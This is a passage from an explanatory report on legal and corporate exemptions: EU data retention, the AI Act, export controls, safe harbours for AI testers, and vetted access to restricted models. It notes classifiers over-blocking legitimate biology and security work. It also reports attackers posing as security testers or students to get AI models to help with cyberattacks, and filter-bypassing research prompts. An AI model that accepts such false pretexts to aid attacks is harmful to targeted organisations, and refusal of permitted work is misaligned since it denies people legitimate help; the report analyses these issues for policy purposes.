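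The court then set out a narrower exemption in *La Quadrature du Net*, the case from France and Belgium. A government may order companies to keep everyone's records if it faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, but the government can renew it if the threat persists. A court, or an independent body whose decisions are binding, must be able to check that the threat and the safeguards exist. To fight serious crime, governments may generally order only targeted retention, for example in areas with a high crime rate, though they can require wider retention of internet addresses.

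In 2022 the court also refused to extend the security exemption to criminal investigations. An Irish jury had convicted Graham Dwyer of murder partly on the basis of phone records that his network had kept under a general retention law. The court held that even murder is not a threat to national security, and that police may not use records kept only for national security to investigate crime. This resembles the separation between intelligence and criminal investigation that the American review court ended in 2002. The ruling did not free Dwyer, because the Irish courts let the evidence stand.

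Governments have mostly kept general retention by formally meeting the court's conditions. In April 2021 France's highest administrative court accepted that terrorism and other threats justified keeping everyone's records, but required the government to reassess the threat at least once a year. The prime minister issued a one-year order that October and renewed it in the following years. Denmark adopted a similar system of one-year orders in 2022. Few large countries can rule out a foreseeable threat of terrorism, so a temporary order can easily become permanent.

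Belgium chose targeted retention instead, in a 2022 law that covers districts where serious crime exceeds a set rate, as well as places such as airports. Critics said the rates were set so low that the law covered most of the country. The government's claim gets more scrutiny under Ireland's law of the same year, because the justice minister must persuade a judge before companies have to keep everyone's records for 12 months. As in the American surveillance court, nobody at that hearing represents the people whose records are affected.

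The Court of Justice's conditions also apply only when a government requires companies to help with surveillance. If an intelligence agency taps a cable without requiring anything of the operator, the directive does not apply, and the limits come from national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

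## Exemptions in AI laws and export rules

EU governments have long resisted EU control over their national security work and obtained an explicit exemption for it in the AI Act of 2024. The Act bans a few practices, imposes duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, postponing the high-risk rules and changing some of the exemptions.

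The table shows who decides whether each main exemption applies. It follows the amended text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

| Exemption | Who decides that it applies | Record the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Military, defence and national security, Article 2(3) | The agency or company itself | None |
| Scientific research, Article 2(6) | The developer | None |
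| Work before release, Article 2(8) | The developer | None, but tests in real-world conditions are not exempt |
| Open-source systems, Article 2(12) | The developer, by choosing a licence | None beyond the licence |
| Live face recognition by police, Article 5 | A court or independent authority | An application, notices to two regulators and yearly reports |
| Systems that are not really high-risk, Article 6(3) | The company that supplies the system | A written assessment and a short public entry |

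### The EU's exemptions for security, research and open source

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so it covers a company that builds targeting software for an army as well as the army itself. Suppliers and users don't have to apply for the exemption or notify a regulator.

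The word "exclusively" is the main limit on the exemption. According to Recital 24 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Act applies once someone uses a military or security system for another purpose, even temporarily. If an army lends the police a program that flags suspicious movements in drone footage, the Act covers the police's use. But a regulator would have to learn of the loan to enforce the Act, and neither the army nor the police has much reason to publicise it.

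*The AI Act National Security Exception*, a post on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argues that the exemption contravenes earlier EU case law. In the data-retention cases, the Court of Justice held that EU law still applied when a government made private companies help with its security work. The phrase about types of entity seems designed to avoid that result, and the court may well accept it, because a legislature can normally limit the scope of its own law. The post's other objection, that national security is hard to separate from public security, is harder to answer. Counter-terrorism belongs to both, and in some countries the same officers handle it sometimes as an intelligence matter and sometimes as a police matter.

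#### Research and testing

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) is broader because it exempts any research, testing or development before a system reaches the market or goes into use, whatever the purpose. It therefore applies to a company's product team as well as a university.

The second exemption ends when the developer supplies the system in the EU or starts using it there for its intended purpose. A company can therefore study a dangerous system for years before the Act's product rules apply, and they may never apply if it uses the system only at its offices in California. The rules for general-purpose models partly close this gap. A company that plans to release a model in Europe must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will reach the threshold for the strictest duties,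 and it may learn this during training.

Testing in real-world conditions isn't exempt. A company that wants to test applicant-ranking software on real job applicants, for example, must send a testing plan to the national regulator, register the test and get the applicants' informed consent. The public normally can't see the registration. If the regulator doesn't reply within 30 days, the company can generally go ahead, much as American encryption exporters could after 2000. The test can last six months, with one extension of the same length. The 2026 amendments opened this route to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

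#### Open source

Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, banned by the Act or subject to its transparency rules, which cover chatbots and deepfakes. The exemption therefore applies mostly to systems on which the Act imposes few duties anyway.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) under an open licence does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The European Commission does not count a licence as open if it restricts use to research or charges the largest users. The exemption does not apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training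 took more than 10²⁵ operations.

The American exemption for published source code had no such limit. The EU's exemption gives most researchers and small firms some relief and keeps the safety duties for the models most likely to cause serious harm. But training compute is a crude measure of danger, and developers keep getting more capability from the same amount.

### Live face recognition

Article 5 bans police from using live face recognition in public places, except for three purposes. They may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in one of the serious crimes the Act lists.

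Police who think a kidnapper is taking a child through a railway station can use live recognition only if their country has passed a law allowing it. They must already have assessed the system's effect on fundamental rights and, except in an emergency, registered it. They must then ask a court or an independent authority for permission to look for that child or that kidnapper, in a particular place and for a limited time. In an emergency they can start using the system first and apply within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete everything. They must also notify two regulators of each use, and the Commission publishes yearly totals.

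For suspects, the crime must be on the list and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Because the list is fixed, a government cannot make insulting its president qualify under Article 5 by raising the penalty, as it could under Israel's spyware declaration.

The exception for terrorism is looser. It requires a "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable" threat, which closely follows the Court of Justice's test for keeping everyone's phone records. Governments have managed to meet that test year after year. Article 5 is somewhat harder to apply broadly because police need permission for each use instead of one order covering the whole country.

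Police can also avoid the ban by filming a crowd and searching the recording the next day, because the ban covers only recognition without "a significant delay". The Act does not specify how many minutes that is. It also limits later searches, including by requiring authorisation, but the 2026 amendments postponed those limits to December 2027. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament let police use face recognition to identify people who commit minor offences, including attending a banned Pride march, which is punishable by a fine. Such an offence could not justify live recognition under Article 5. Civil liberties groups argued that the Hungarian system worked fast enough to count as live, but whether it does depends on how quickly police compare the pictures.

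Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, objects more broadly to the Act's exemptions for police and border agencies. Studies for EU institutions have suggested using AI to detect "irregular travelling patterns" and to assign asylum seekers to detention centres, although Statewatch knew of no agency that was doing so. The public might not find out if one did, because these agencies register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database.

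### Companies that exempt themselves

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as education, employment and credit. Under Article 6(3), a company that supplies a system for one of these uses can decide that it does not pose a significant risk and is therefore exempt. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data.
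- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A program that sorts job applications by language could probably qualify. A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so a program that builds a profile of each applicant's character could not qualify.

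The company writes down its assessment before selling the system, and a regulator can ask to see it, but nobody has to approve it first. This is self-classification, like an exporter's decision to use a licence exception, and the case for it is similar. Software of this kind is so common that advance review would require regulators to check a very large number of harmless products.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it harder to avoid the rules through wording alone. A company that markets a general-purpose assistant for almost any task, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, would be treated as intending those uses too. A disclaimer would not keep the system out of the high-risk category if, for example, the terms of service forbid using it to choose employees but the advertisements show a recruiter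 doing so. The exemption would also be unavailable for one step in a chain of AI agents if that step contributes to the high-risk purpose. The guidelines aren't binding. The Act required the Commission to issue them by February 2026, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the final version was due by the end of the year.

#### The fight over the register

A company that exempts itself must also register the system in a public EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this requirement. The Commission estimated that registration took no more than two and a half hours and cost a company €100.

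Fifty-two organisations and eight individuals objected in an open letter, epicenter.works' *A call to EU legislators*. They pointed out that regulators would not know how many companies had exempted themselves, so they could not notice if one country had 3,000 exemptions and another had six. Honest companies might also lose business to rivals that quietly opted out. The EU's data protection authorities also advised against the change, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

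Parliament and the governments kept the register but shortened the entries. A company must still give its name, the system's intended purpose and which of the four conditions it relies on. It no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where the system is available. The amending regulation describes this as a more proportionate way to keep the register useful. But the saving must be a fraction of €100, and anyone making the comparison in the open letter would need the deleted list of countries.

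*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations, welcomed the decision to keep the register but warned that the missing details would make systems hard to track across borders. Regulators can still use the shorter entry to find out whom to ask for the full assessment. Journalists and rejected job applicants lose more because they have no right to see that assessment.

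Regulators can fine a company that deliberately misclassifies a system to escape the rules. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover (whichever is higher, for a large company). The Act does not require regulators to check any particular share of the entries, so how many they check will depend largely on how many staff they have.

No company has yet had to rely on Article 6(3), since the rules for Annex III uses start only on 2 December 2027. The rules will not apply to systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. EDRi fears that companies will rush products to market before the deadline. The amendments also moved machinery out of the part of the Act that applies the high-risk rules directly. Machinery law will cover those systems instead, but EDRi doubts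 that it can address problems such as the monitoring of factory workers.

### Protective uses under the AI Act

The AI Act has no general exemption for defensive work, but several of its rules have exceptions that cover some of it. The high-risk category for critical infrastructure excludes systems intended only for cybersecurity, as Cuatrecasas (2026) notes in its summary of the draft guidelines. The category for credit scoring excludes fraud detection. Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons, so a system that detects when a lorry driver is falling asleep may be lawful.

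The 2026 amendments widened an exemption that allows sensitive personal data to be used to detect and correct bias in AI systems. To find out whether a lending model treats ethnic groups differently, a bank usually needs to know its customers' ethnicity, which EU data protection law normally stops it from processing. The original Act exempted suppliers of high-risk systems. The exemption now also covers organisations that use those systems and suppliers of other AI. They must show that no other data would work, and must restrict access to the data, record why they needed it and delete it afterwards.

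EDRi objects that this could make the use of highly sensitive data routine, and that regulators see little of what happens with systems outside the high-risk category. Both concerns are reasonable, but the alternative is that a bank could discriminate without being able to measure it.

The other new exemption concerns testing. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, including general systems whose makers have not put adequate safeguards in place. A company can hardly check its safeguards without trying to defeat them, and if it succeeds, the system produces an illegal image. The ban therefore does not apply where national law provides a defence, and the regulation's introduction gives red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it) as an example. But the example covers tests of whether a system complies with the ban, and protection still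 depends on each country's criminal law, so a test that is legal in one member state could be a crime in another.

### State laws and federal bills in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Universities do not need a special exemption because hardly any could afford to train such a model, and none sells AI on the scale the law targets.

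The law's exemptions are mostly in its definitions. Giving outsiders access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deploying it, so a company can let testers in before it publishes the report required for a new model. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that a model provides if people can find it in much the same form elsewhere. The second exclusion, a publication test, makes sense for a fact in a textbook, but a model that collects scattered facts and explains how to combine them may be more dangerous than any of its sources.

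California treats unreleased models more strictly than the EU's product rules do. The largest developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets similar thresholds but exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research. At present, the thresholds probably already exclude every institution this would exempt, but the exemption could matter if a group of universities pooled public money for a very large model.

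Congress has not passed a comparable law. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers of the largest models to submit them to an Energy Department testing programme before release. It appears to have no general exemption for research or defensive work. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced the same month, would let companies apply to the White House science office for two-year waivers from federal rules, renewable up to a total of ten years. Applicants would have to explain the expected benefits and risks, but the waivers would not be limited to protective uses.

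### Open weights and remote access in export rules

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued an export framework known in the industry as the AI Diffusion Rule. It controlled "closed" model weights, those the developer had not published, as Hogan Lovells' *Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains. The control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Published weights remained exempt, as published software usually is.

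The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time, and it knew of no open model that had reached the threshold. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download the open model instead. One company could therefore have lifted the controls on its competitors' models by publishing a more powerful one. BIS could justify exempting open models only while they lagged behind closed ones, and the rule had no way to stop a dangerous open model from being published.

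This was never tested, because in May 2025, two days before most exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. The announcement caused confusion about chips as well as weights. Quartz (2026) reported questions over whether Chinese AI companies had bought advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without the required licences. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that a company headquartered in China needs a licence wherever the chips are going. The law firm Greenberg Traurig said this rule dated from 2023 and had never lapsed.

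Ordinary export controls did not stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in someone else's data centre, because renting does not move a chip across a border. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this by controlling what the chips are used for. According to Morrison Foerster's client summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) described the aim as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

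The word "significant" effectively exempts small customers. A Chinese start-up that rents a few chips for an afternoon should not trigger the requirement, but a data centre operator has to notice if many small orders come from the same parent company.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because officials feared that buyers there would pass them on. For these countries, it exempts deliveries to companies with American headquarters or an American parent, if the exporter reports them. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Morrison Foerster's summary mentions no similar exemption from the separate control on computing power for Chinese companies, so the American company would still have to watch its customers.

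Both tests depend on ownership, not purpose. A Chinese company that designs cancer drugs therefore needs the same licence as one that trains models for the army, and it has to argue for it to the licensing officers.

### Legal protection for people who test AI systems

A doctoral student suspects that a chatbot gives worse loan advice to people with foreign-sounding names. She writes prompts that bypass its filters, sends thousands of them from several accounts and plans to publish the results. In the United States, she has to consider copyright law, computer-crime law and the company's terms of service.

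#### Copyright law

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. It has exceptions for encryption research and security testing, but the one for security testing requires permission from the computer's owner or operator. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. Since 2016, one of these has protected good-faith security research.

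That exemption covers a researcher who takes apart the software on a device she has lawfully acquired. A chatbot runs on the company's computers, so the student would need the company's authorisation. The exemption also protects only work on a "security flaw or vulnerability", and unfair loan advice is probably neither.

In the round that ended in October 2024, petitioners requested an exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Justice Department's computer-crime section supported protecting such work, but the Copyright Office advised against the exemption, and the Librarian refused it.

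The Copyright Office found that the petitioners had not shown that section 1201 prevented their research. Much of the research consisted of typing prompts into a service the researcher was allowed to use, which was not clearly circumvention. The main obstacles were suspended accounts, prompt limits and restrictive terms of service. Companies imposed these through their control of their own platforms, and an exemption from copyright law would not have removed them. The Office accepted that the research was important but suggested that Congress or other agencies were better placed to help.

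This reasoning is sound but limited. It implies that ordinary prompting is unlikely to break section 1201, which gives the student some comfort, but it does not bind a court. So a researcher with a cautious university lawyer may still give up a project over a risk that the Copyright Office considered small. The current exemptions last until October 2027, when the Librarian is due to issue the next set.

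#### Computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under it for good-faith security research. The policy, which appears to remain in force, takes its definition of such research from the copyright exemption. Researchers must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to make products or services safer. Someone who finds a flaw and then demands money from the company does not qualify.

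Under the same policy, prosecutors should not charge people merely for breaking a website's terms of service. That may help the student more than the part about research, since her work concerns fairness rather than security. She could not enforce either part in court. A later attorney general could withdraw the policy, and it does not bind state prosecutors or stop the company from suing her.

#### Promises by companies

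In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they test the companies' systems in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

The second promise addresses the problem the Copyright Office identified, but it is harder for a company to keep. A researcher who tries to make a model explain how to build a bomb sends the same prompts as someone who wants to build one. If the company has to leave the account open whenever the user claims to be a researcher, it has created a purpose test that anyone can pass. Longpre and his colleagues suggested letting universities or other independent bodies vouch for researchers, or giving suspended users a fair appeal. Vouching bases the decision on who the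 user is instead of their purpose, as the companies' own access programmes do. Vouching works less well for independent testers, who have found many of the known flaws.

Some companies had already promised not to sue people who reported conventional security flaws, such as a bug that exposed customers' data, but these promises often did not cover the behaviour of AI models themselves. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, published a standard promise that its clients can adopt to cover good-faith AI research.

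The EU went further in its July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to give independent evaluators free access and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats, and they must follow the company's disclosure policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

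This comes close to what Longpre and his colleagues wanted. However, the company chooses the evaluators under criteria it publishes itself, so the student with the loan question would be protected only if the company selected her. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 and could in principle question criteria that kept critics out.

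An American researcher who tests whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material may commit a federal crime if it does, even with the developer's written permission. US law has no clear equivalent of the EU's new allowance for red-teaming. Testers can instead check separately whether the model will produce lawful images of adult nudity and lawful images of children, and infer from the results whether it could produce abuse material.

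## Vetted access to restricted AI capabilities

AI companies also limit the help their platforms give with cyberattacks and dangerous biology. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, relaxed some of these limits for security professionals and scientists whose identity and purpose they had checked. This is vetted access, which the companies usually call trusted access.

Anthropic offers its most capable model under two names: Claude Fable 5.2, which the public can use, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which only vetted customers can use. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Approval therefore unlocks abilities that the public version already contains, as a bank's special certificate did in the export browsers of 1997. Unlike Fortify's users, customers can't unlock these abilities by altering the software,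 because they never receive a copy of the model.

### Why better filters are not enough

The main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for restricted content. When the biology classifier on Fable 5, an earlier version, detected a restricted task, the system passed the request to a weaker model. But a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may ask the same question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

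Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate honest users. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. This cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in its own tests, so by the company's own standards, most of what it had been blocking was harmless. Patients could now ask about their laboratory results, but the classifier still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

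A more accurate classifier can't help the virologist much, because the same question would be dangerous coming from someone else. To help her, the company has to find out who she is.

### Access for security work

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company later added higher levels for people willing to give more proof that they were defenders. By April, the program was expanding from a limited group to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026).

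OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes the access levels in mid-2026. Most approved defenders used GPT-5.5, the ordinary model, with fewer blocks on tasks such as analysing malware. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for penetration testing (attacking a network, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses). Applicants described their organisation and intended work, and buying a contract didn't guarantee approval. OpenAI also considered how much an applicant could "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a criterion that probably favours well-known firms.

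Approved users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell or share their access. Under OpenAI's terms for organisations, the answers on the application form become part of the customer's contract, so a company that lies on the form breaches its contract and might also commit fraud. An exporter who misuses a licence exception faces a greater threat, because the export rules themselves allow prison sentences.

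Anthropic at first chose which defenders got access. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies.

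Other professionals could apply to Anthropic's separate Cyber Verification Program, which at first offered a single level of access to weaker models. In an approval letter that the software company Fintable received in September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had adjusted its safeguards to allow "the cyber use cases you described". The applicant's description of its purpose therefore helped determine which uses were allowed.

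In October, Anthropic expanded the programme to three levels and added its strongest models. The table is based on the current rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| What it allows | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
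| Main evidence | Identity and a description of the work | Proof of a record in security testing | Authority to test such systems, and reasons why Red Team Access is not enough |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual must show a passport or other official photo identification, and may have to take a live selfie. The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the type of applicant. For example, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent client reference or edited report. A criminal could assemble all of this, but it would take time and leave traceable records.

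Applicants must also protect their accounts, since someone who steals an approved account doesn't need to pass any checks. Organisations that want Red Team Access must confirm that they run background checks on staff and control the devices they use. From 15 December, even Defense Access will no longer work with long-lived API keys, the passwords that let a customer's software use the model, because anyone who copies such a key can use it.

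Approval covers work on the customer's own systems. A firm that wants to use the model for clients must get separate approval for each service, and its clients may not send requests to the model themselves. Prohibited uses at every level include extortion, mass destruction of data and election interference. If an organisation gives Red Team or Specialized Access to too many people, all its workspaces lose that access until the organisation is back within the limit.

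#### Monitoring and withdrawal

Anthropic normally keeps the prompts and answers of Mythos users for 30 days. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and people review the flags. Some organisations are exempt from this record-keeping and can remain exempt for their internal work. This exemption makes it harder to investigate them after an attack. But stored prompts are also a risk, because they may describe unfixed flaws. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers keep the records in cloud storage that the customers control.

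The company can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can still use the public models and can apply again after seven days.

An earlier version of the rules, also titled *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), lists reasons for refusal. Anthropic considers whether it can confirm what an organisation does, whether someone might divert the capabilities, and whether a government could compel the organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, though government red teams can apply. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, exempts military and national security uses entirely.

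### Access for biologists

Biologists waited longer than security professionals for access to Anthropic's strongest models. In August 2026, Anthropic said that biologists and chemists would still have to use its weaker Opus models, although it had enrolled the first participants in a programme it was developing with the US government. It has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which researchers can apply to use Mythos 5.2 with looser biology safeguards. Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't give access to restricted biology capabilities.

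OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to "select institutions" that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety controls, security and planned work. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still refuse to help with weapons, and OpenAI monitors for abuse. The company concedes that its ordinary safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

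An independent biologist can't join OpenAI's biology programme, whereas an independent security researcher can apply to Trusted Access for Cyber. There is a reasonable case for this difference. Universities and drug companies usually have their own safety staff, who can help check a project, and an AI company can't take back a dangerous answer once it has supplied one. The 2026 US pathogen policy also exempts purely computational design, so the AI company's check may be the only outside review of a project before laboratory work begins.

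The safeguards seem to make little difference for most scientific work. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a broad test of scientific tasks, compared with 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes such gaps to its safeguards. A test made up mainly of virology tasks would presumably show a much larger gap.

### What Glasswing found and what it fixed

By June, the first 50 or so Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated serious or critical, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). One of Anthropic's own early finds was a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a computer running OpenBSD crash the machine. OpenBSD's developers fixed it before Anthropic described it.

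An independent count of fixes is much less impressive. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that the security firm VulnCheck had examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI, and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that maintainers had been told about. That means only about 4% were marked as fixed. The ledger and the partners' total may cover different flaws, and maintainers may have fixed some without anyone updating the ledger. But the gap is so large that slow record-keeping probably doesn't explain all of it.

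Access to the most powerful models may matter less for repairing flaws than for finding them. CyberScoop reported that users of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that then ran on a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in about three weeks. Someone still has to check that each report is correct and that the repair doesn't break anything else, and for much open-source software that person is a volunteer.

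Anthropic initially supported Glasswing with up to $100 million in credits for its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced another $35 million in credits for open-source security. Credits pay for computing that helps find more flaws and draft repairs, but they don't pay volunteers to review them.

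Some defenders couldn't get the help they wanted at all. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company had deliberately made Fable 5's safeguards conservative, so they might also divert legitimate security work to a weaker model. Approved users still encounter mistaken refusals, and high demand has pushed review times for Red Team Access past two weeks. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish how many applicants it refuses, so outsiders can't tell how common these problems are.

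### False claims and resold access

Attackers have already claimed to be doing legitimate security work to get help from AI models, and vetted access is meant to check such claims. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. The attackers had told the model that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing defences. Google reported the same month that hackers had posed as students in a security competition to get help from its Gemini model.

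These people only had to give a model a plausible story, which it had no way to check. Under vetted access, they have to persuade a company that can look up a business registration or ask for a passport. The company is still checking who they are and what they have done before, so vetting works poorly against a real security firm that also does secret work for a spy agency.

Attackers can also avoid the check by buying access from someone else. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November 2026 that attackers were using illicitly resold access to AI models, along with cheap open ones. A resold ordinary account keeps its usual safeguards, so a vetted account, which has fewer, would be worth more to a criminal. Its owner's good record would also help hide the buyer's activity.

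### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, 100,000 people apply for vetted access, and 100 of them are malicious. Screening stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest. Ten attackers get in, and 4,995 honest applicants are refused.

About one approved user in 9,500 is now an attacker, compared with one applicant in 1,000. But the company has turned away more than 55 honest people for every attacker it stopped, because honest applicants are so numerous that even a small error rate produces thousands of wrongful refusals. Stricter screening that stopped 99% of attackers but refused 20% of honest applicants would let in only one attacker and turn away 19,980 honest people.

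The table shows what happens if one of the ten attackers sells account access to the 90 who failed screening. It also shows the effect of monitoring that closes 80% of malicious accounts and mistakenly closes 0.5% of honest ones.

| Situation | Attackers with access | Honest applicants without access |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone admitted | 100 | 0 |
| Screening only | 10 | 4,995 |
| Screening, then resale of one account | 100 | 4,995 |
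| Screening and monitoring, no resale | 2 | About 5,470 |

If one approved user resells an account, screening loses all its benefit, but the honest applicants it rejected remain shut out. If accounts are also monitored, the number of remaining attackers depends mostly on whether monitoring catches the resold account. About two remain if it does, and about 93 if it doesn't. A shared account should be easier to catch than most, since 91 people are unlikely to behave like one customer.

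Attackers could also steal accounts from honest users. There are 94,905 of these accounts, so stealing one in a thousand would give attackers about 95, compared with the ten they obtained by applying. This is a good reason for the companies to require strong login security as well as proof of identity.

If every rejected applicant reapplied once and the second decision didn't depend on the first, the number of honest people refused would fall from 4,995 to about 250, but the number of attackers admitted would rise from ten to 19. In practice, a second review of the same evidence will often produce the same result, so honest applicants gain most if the company tells them what was missing, though this would also show attackers what to forge.

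In this example, monitoring has a better trade-off than stricter screening. It removes eight more attackers but also about 475 honest users, whereas the stricter screening removes nine attackers and 14,985 honest users. But monitoring works only after someone starts using the model. A cyberattack usually takes many requests, which gives the company time to notice a pattern, but in biology a few answers might be enough to help an attacker. The companies therefore have reason to screen biologists more strictly.

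### Giving defenders a head start

If attackers and defenders received a powerful model on the same day, an attacker could exploit a newly found flaw within hours, while defenders would still have to write a patch, test it and persuade millions of people to install it. Earlier access gives defenders time to do this. An attacker who later obtains the same model can't exploit that flaw against anyone who has installed the patch.

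Early access gives defenders only a temporary head start. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*. On that forecast, some of the flaws in VulnCheck's count may still be unfixed when attackers can find them. Early access is useful only to the extent that people can fix flaws before then.

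Defenders may also need stronger access than the public, even after the head start ends. For example, an analyst trying to work out what a piece of malware does may need a detailed explanation that the public version of a model would refuse to give.

#### Large companies and allied countries

The first Glasswing partners included some of the richest companies in the world. Anthropic had a good reason to choose them, because billions of people use their software and a repair by Apple or Microsoft protects customers outside the project. But CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, also got months of access before most of their competitors. When the programme changed in October, existing Glasswing members qualified for Specialized Access without a new review, at least for current models.

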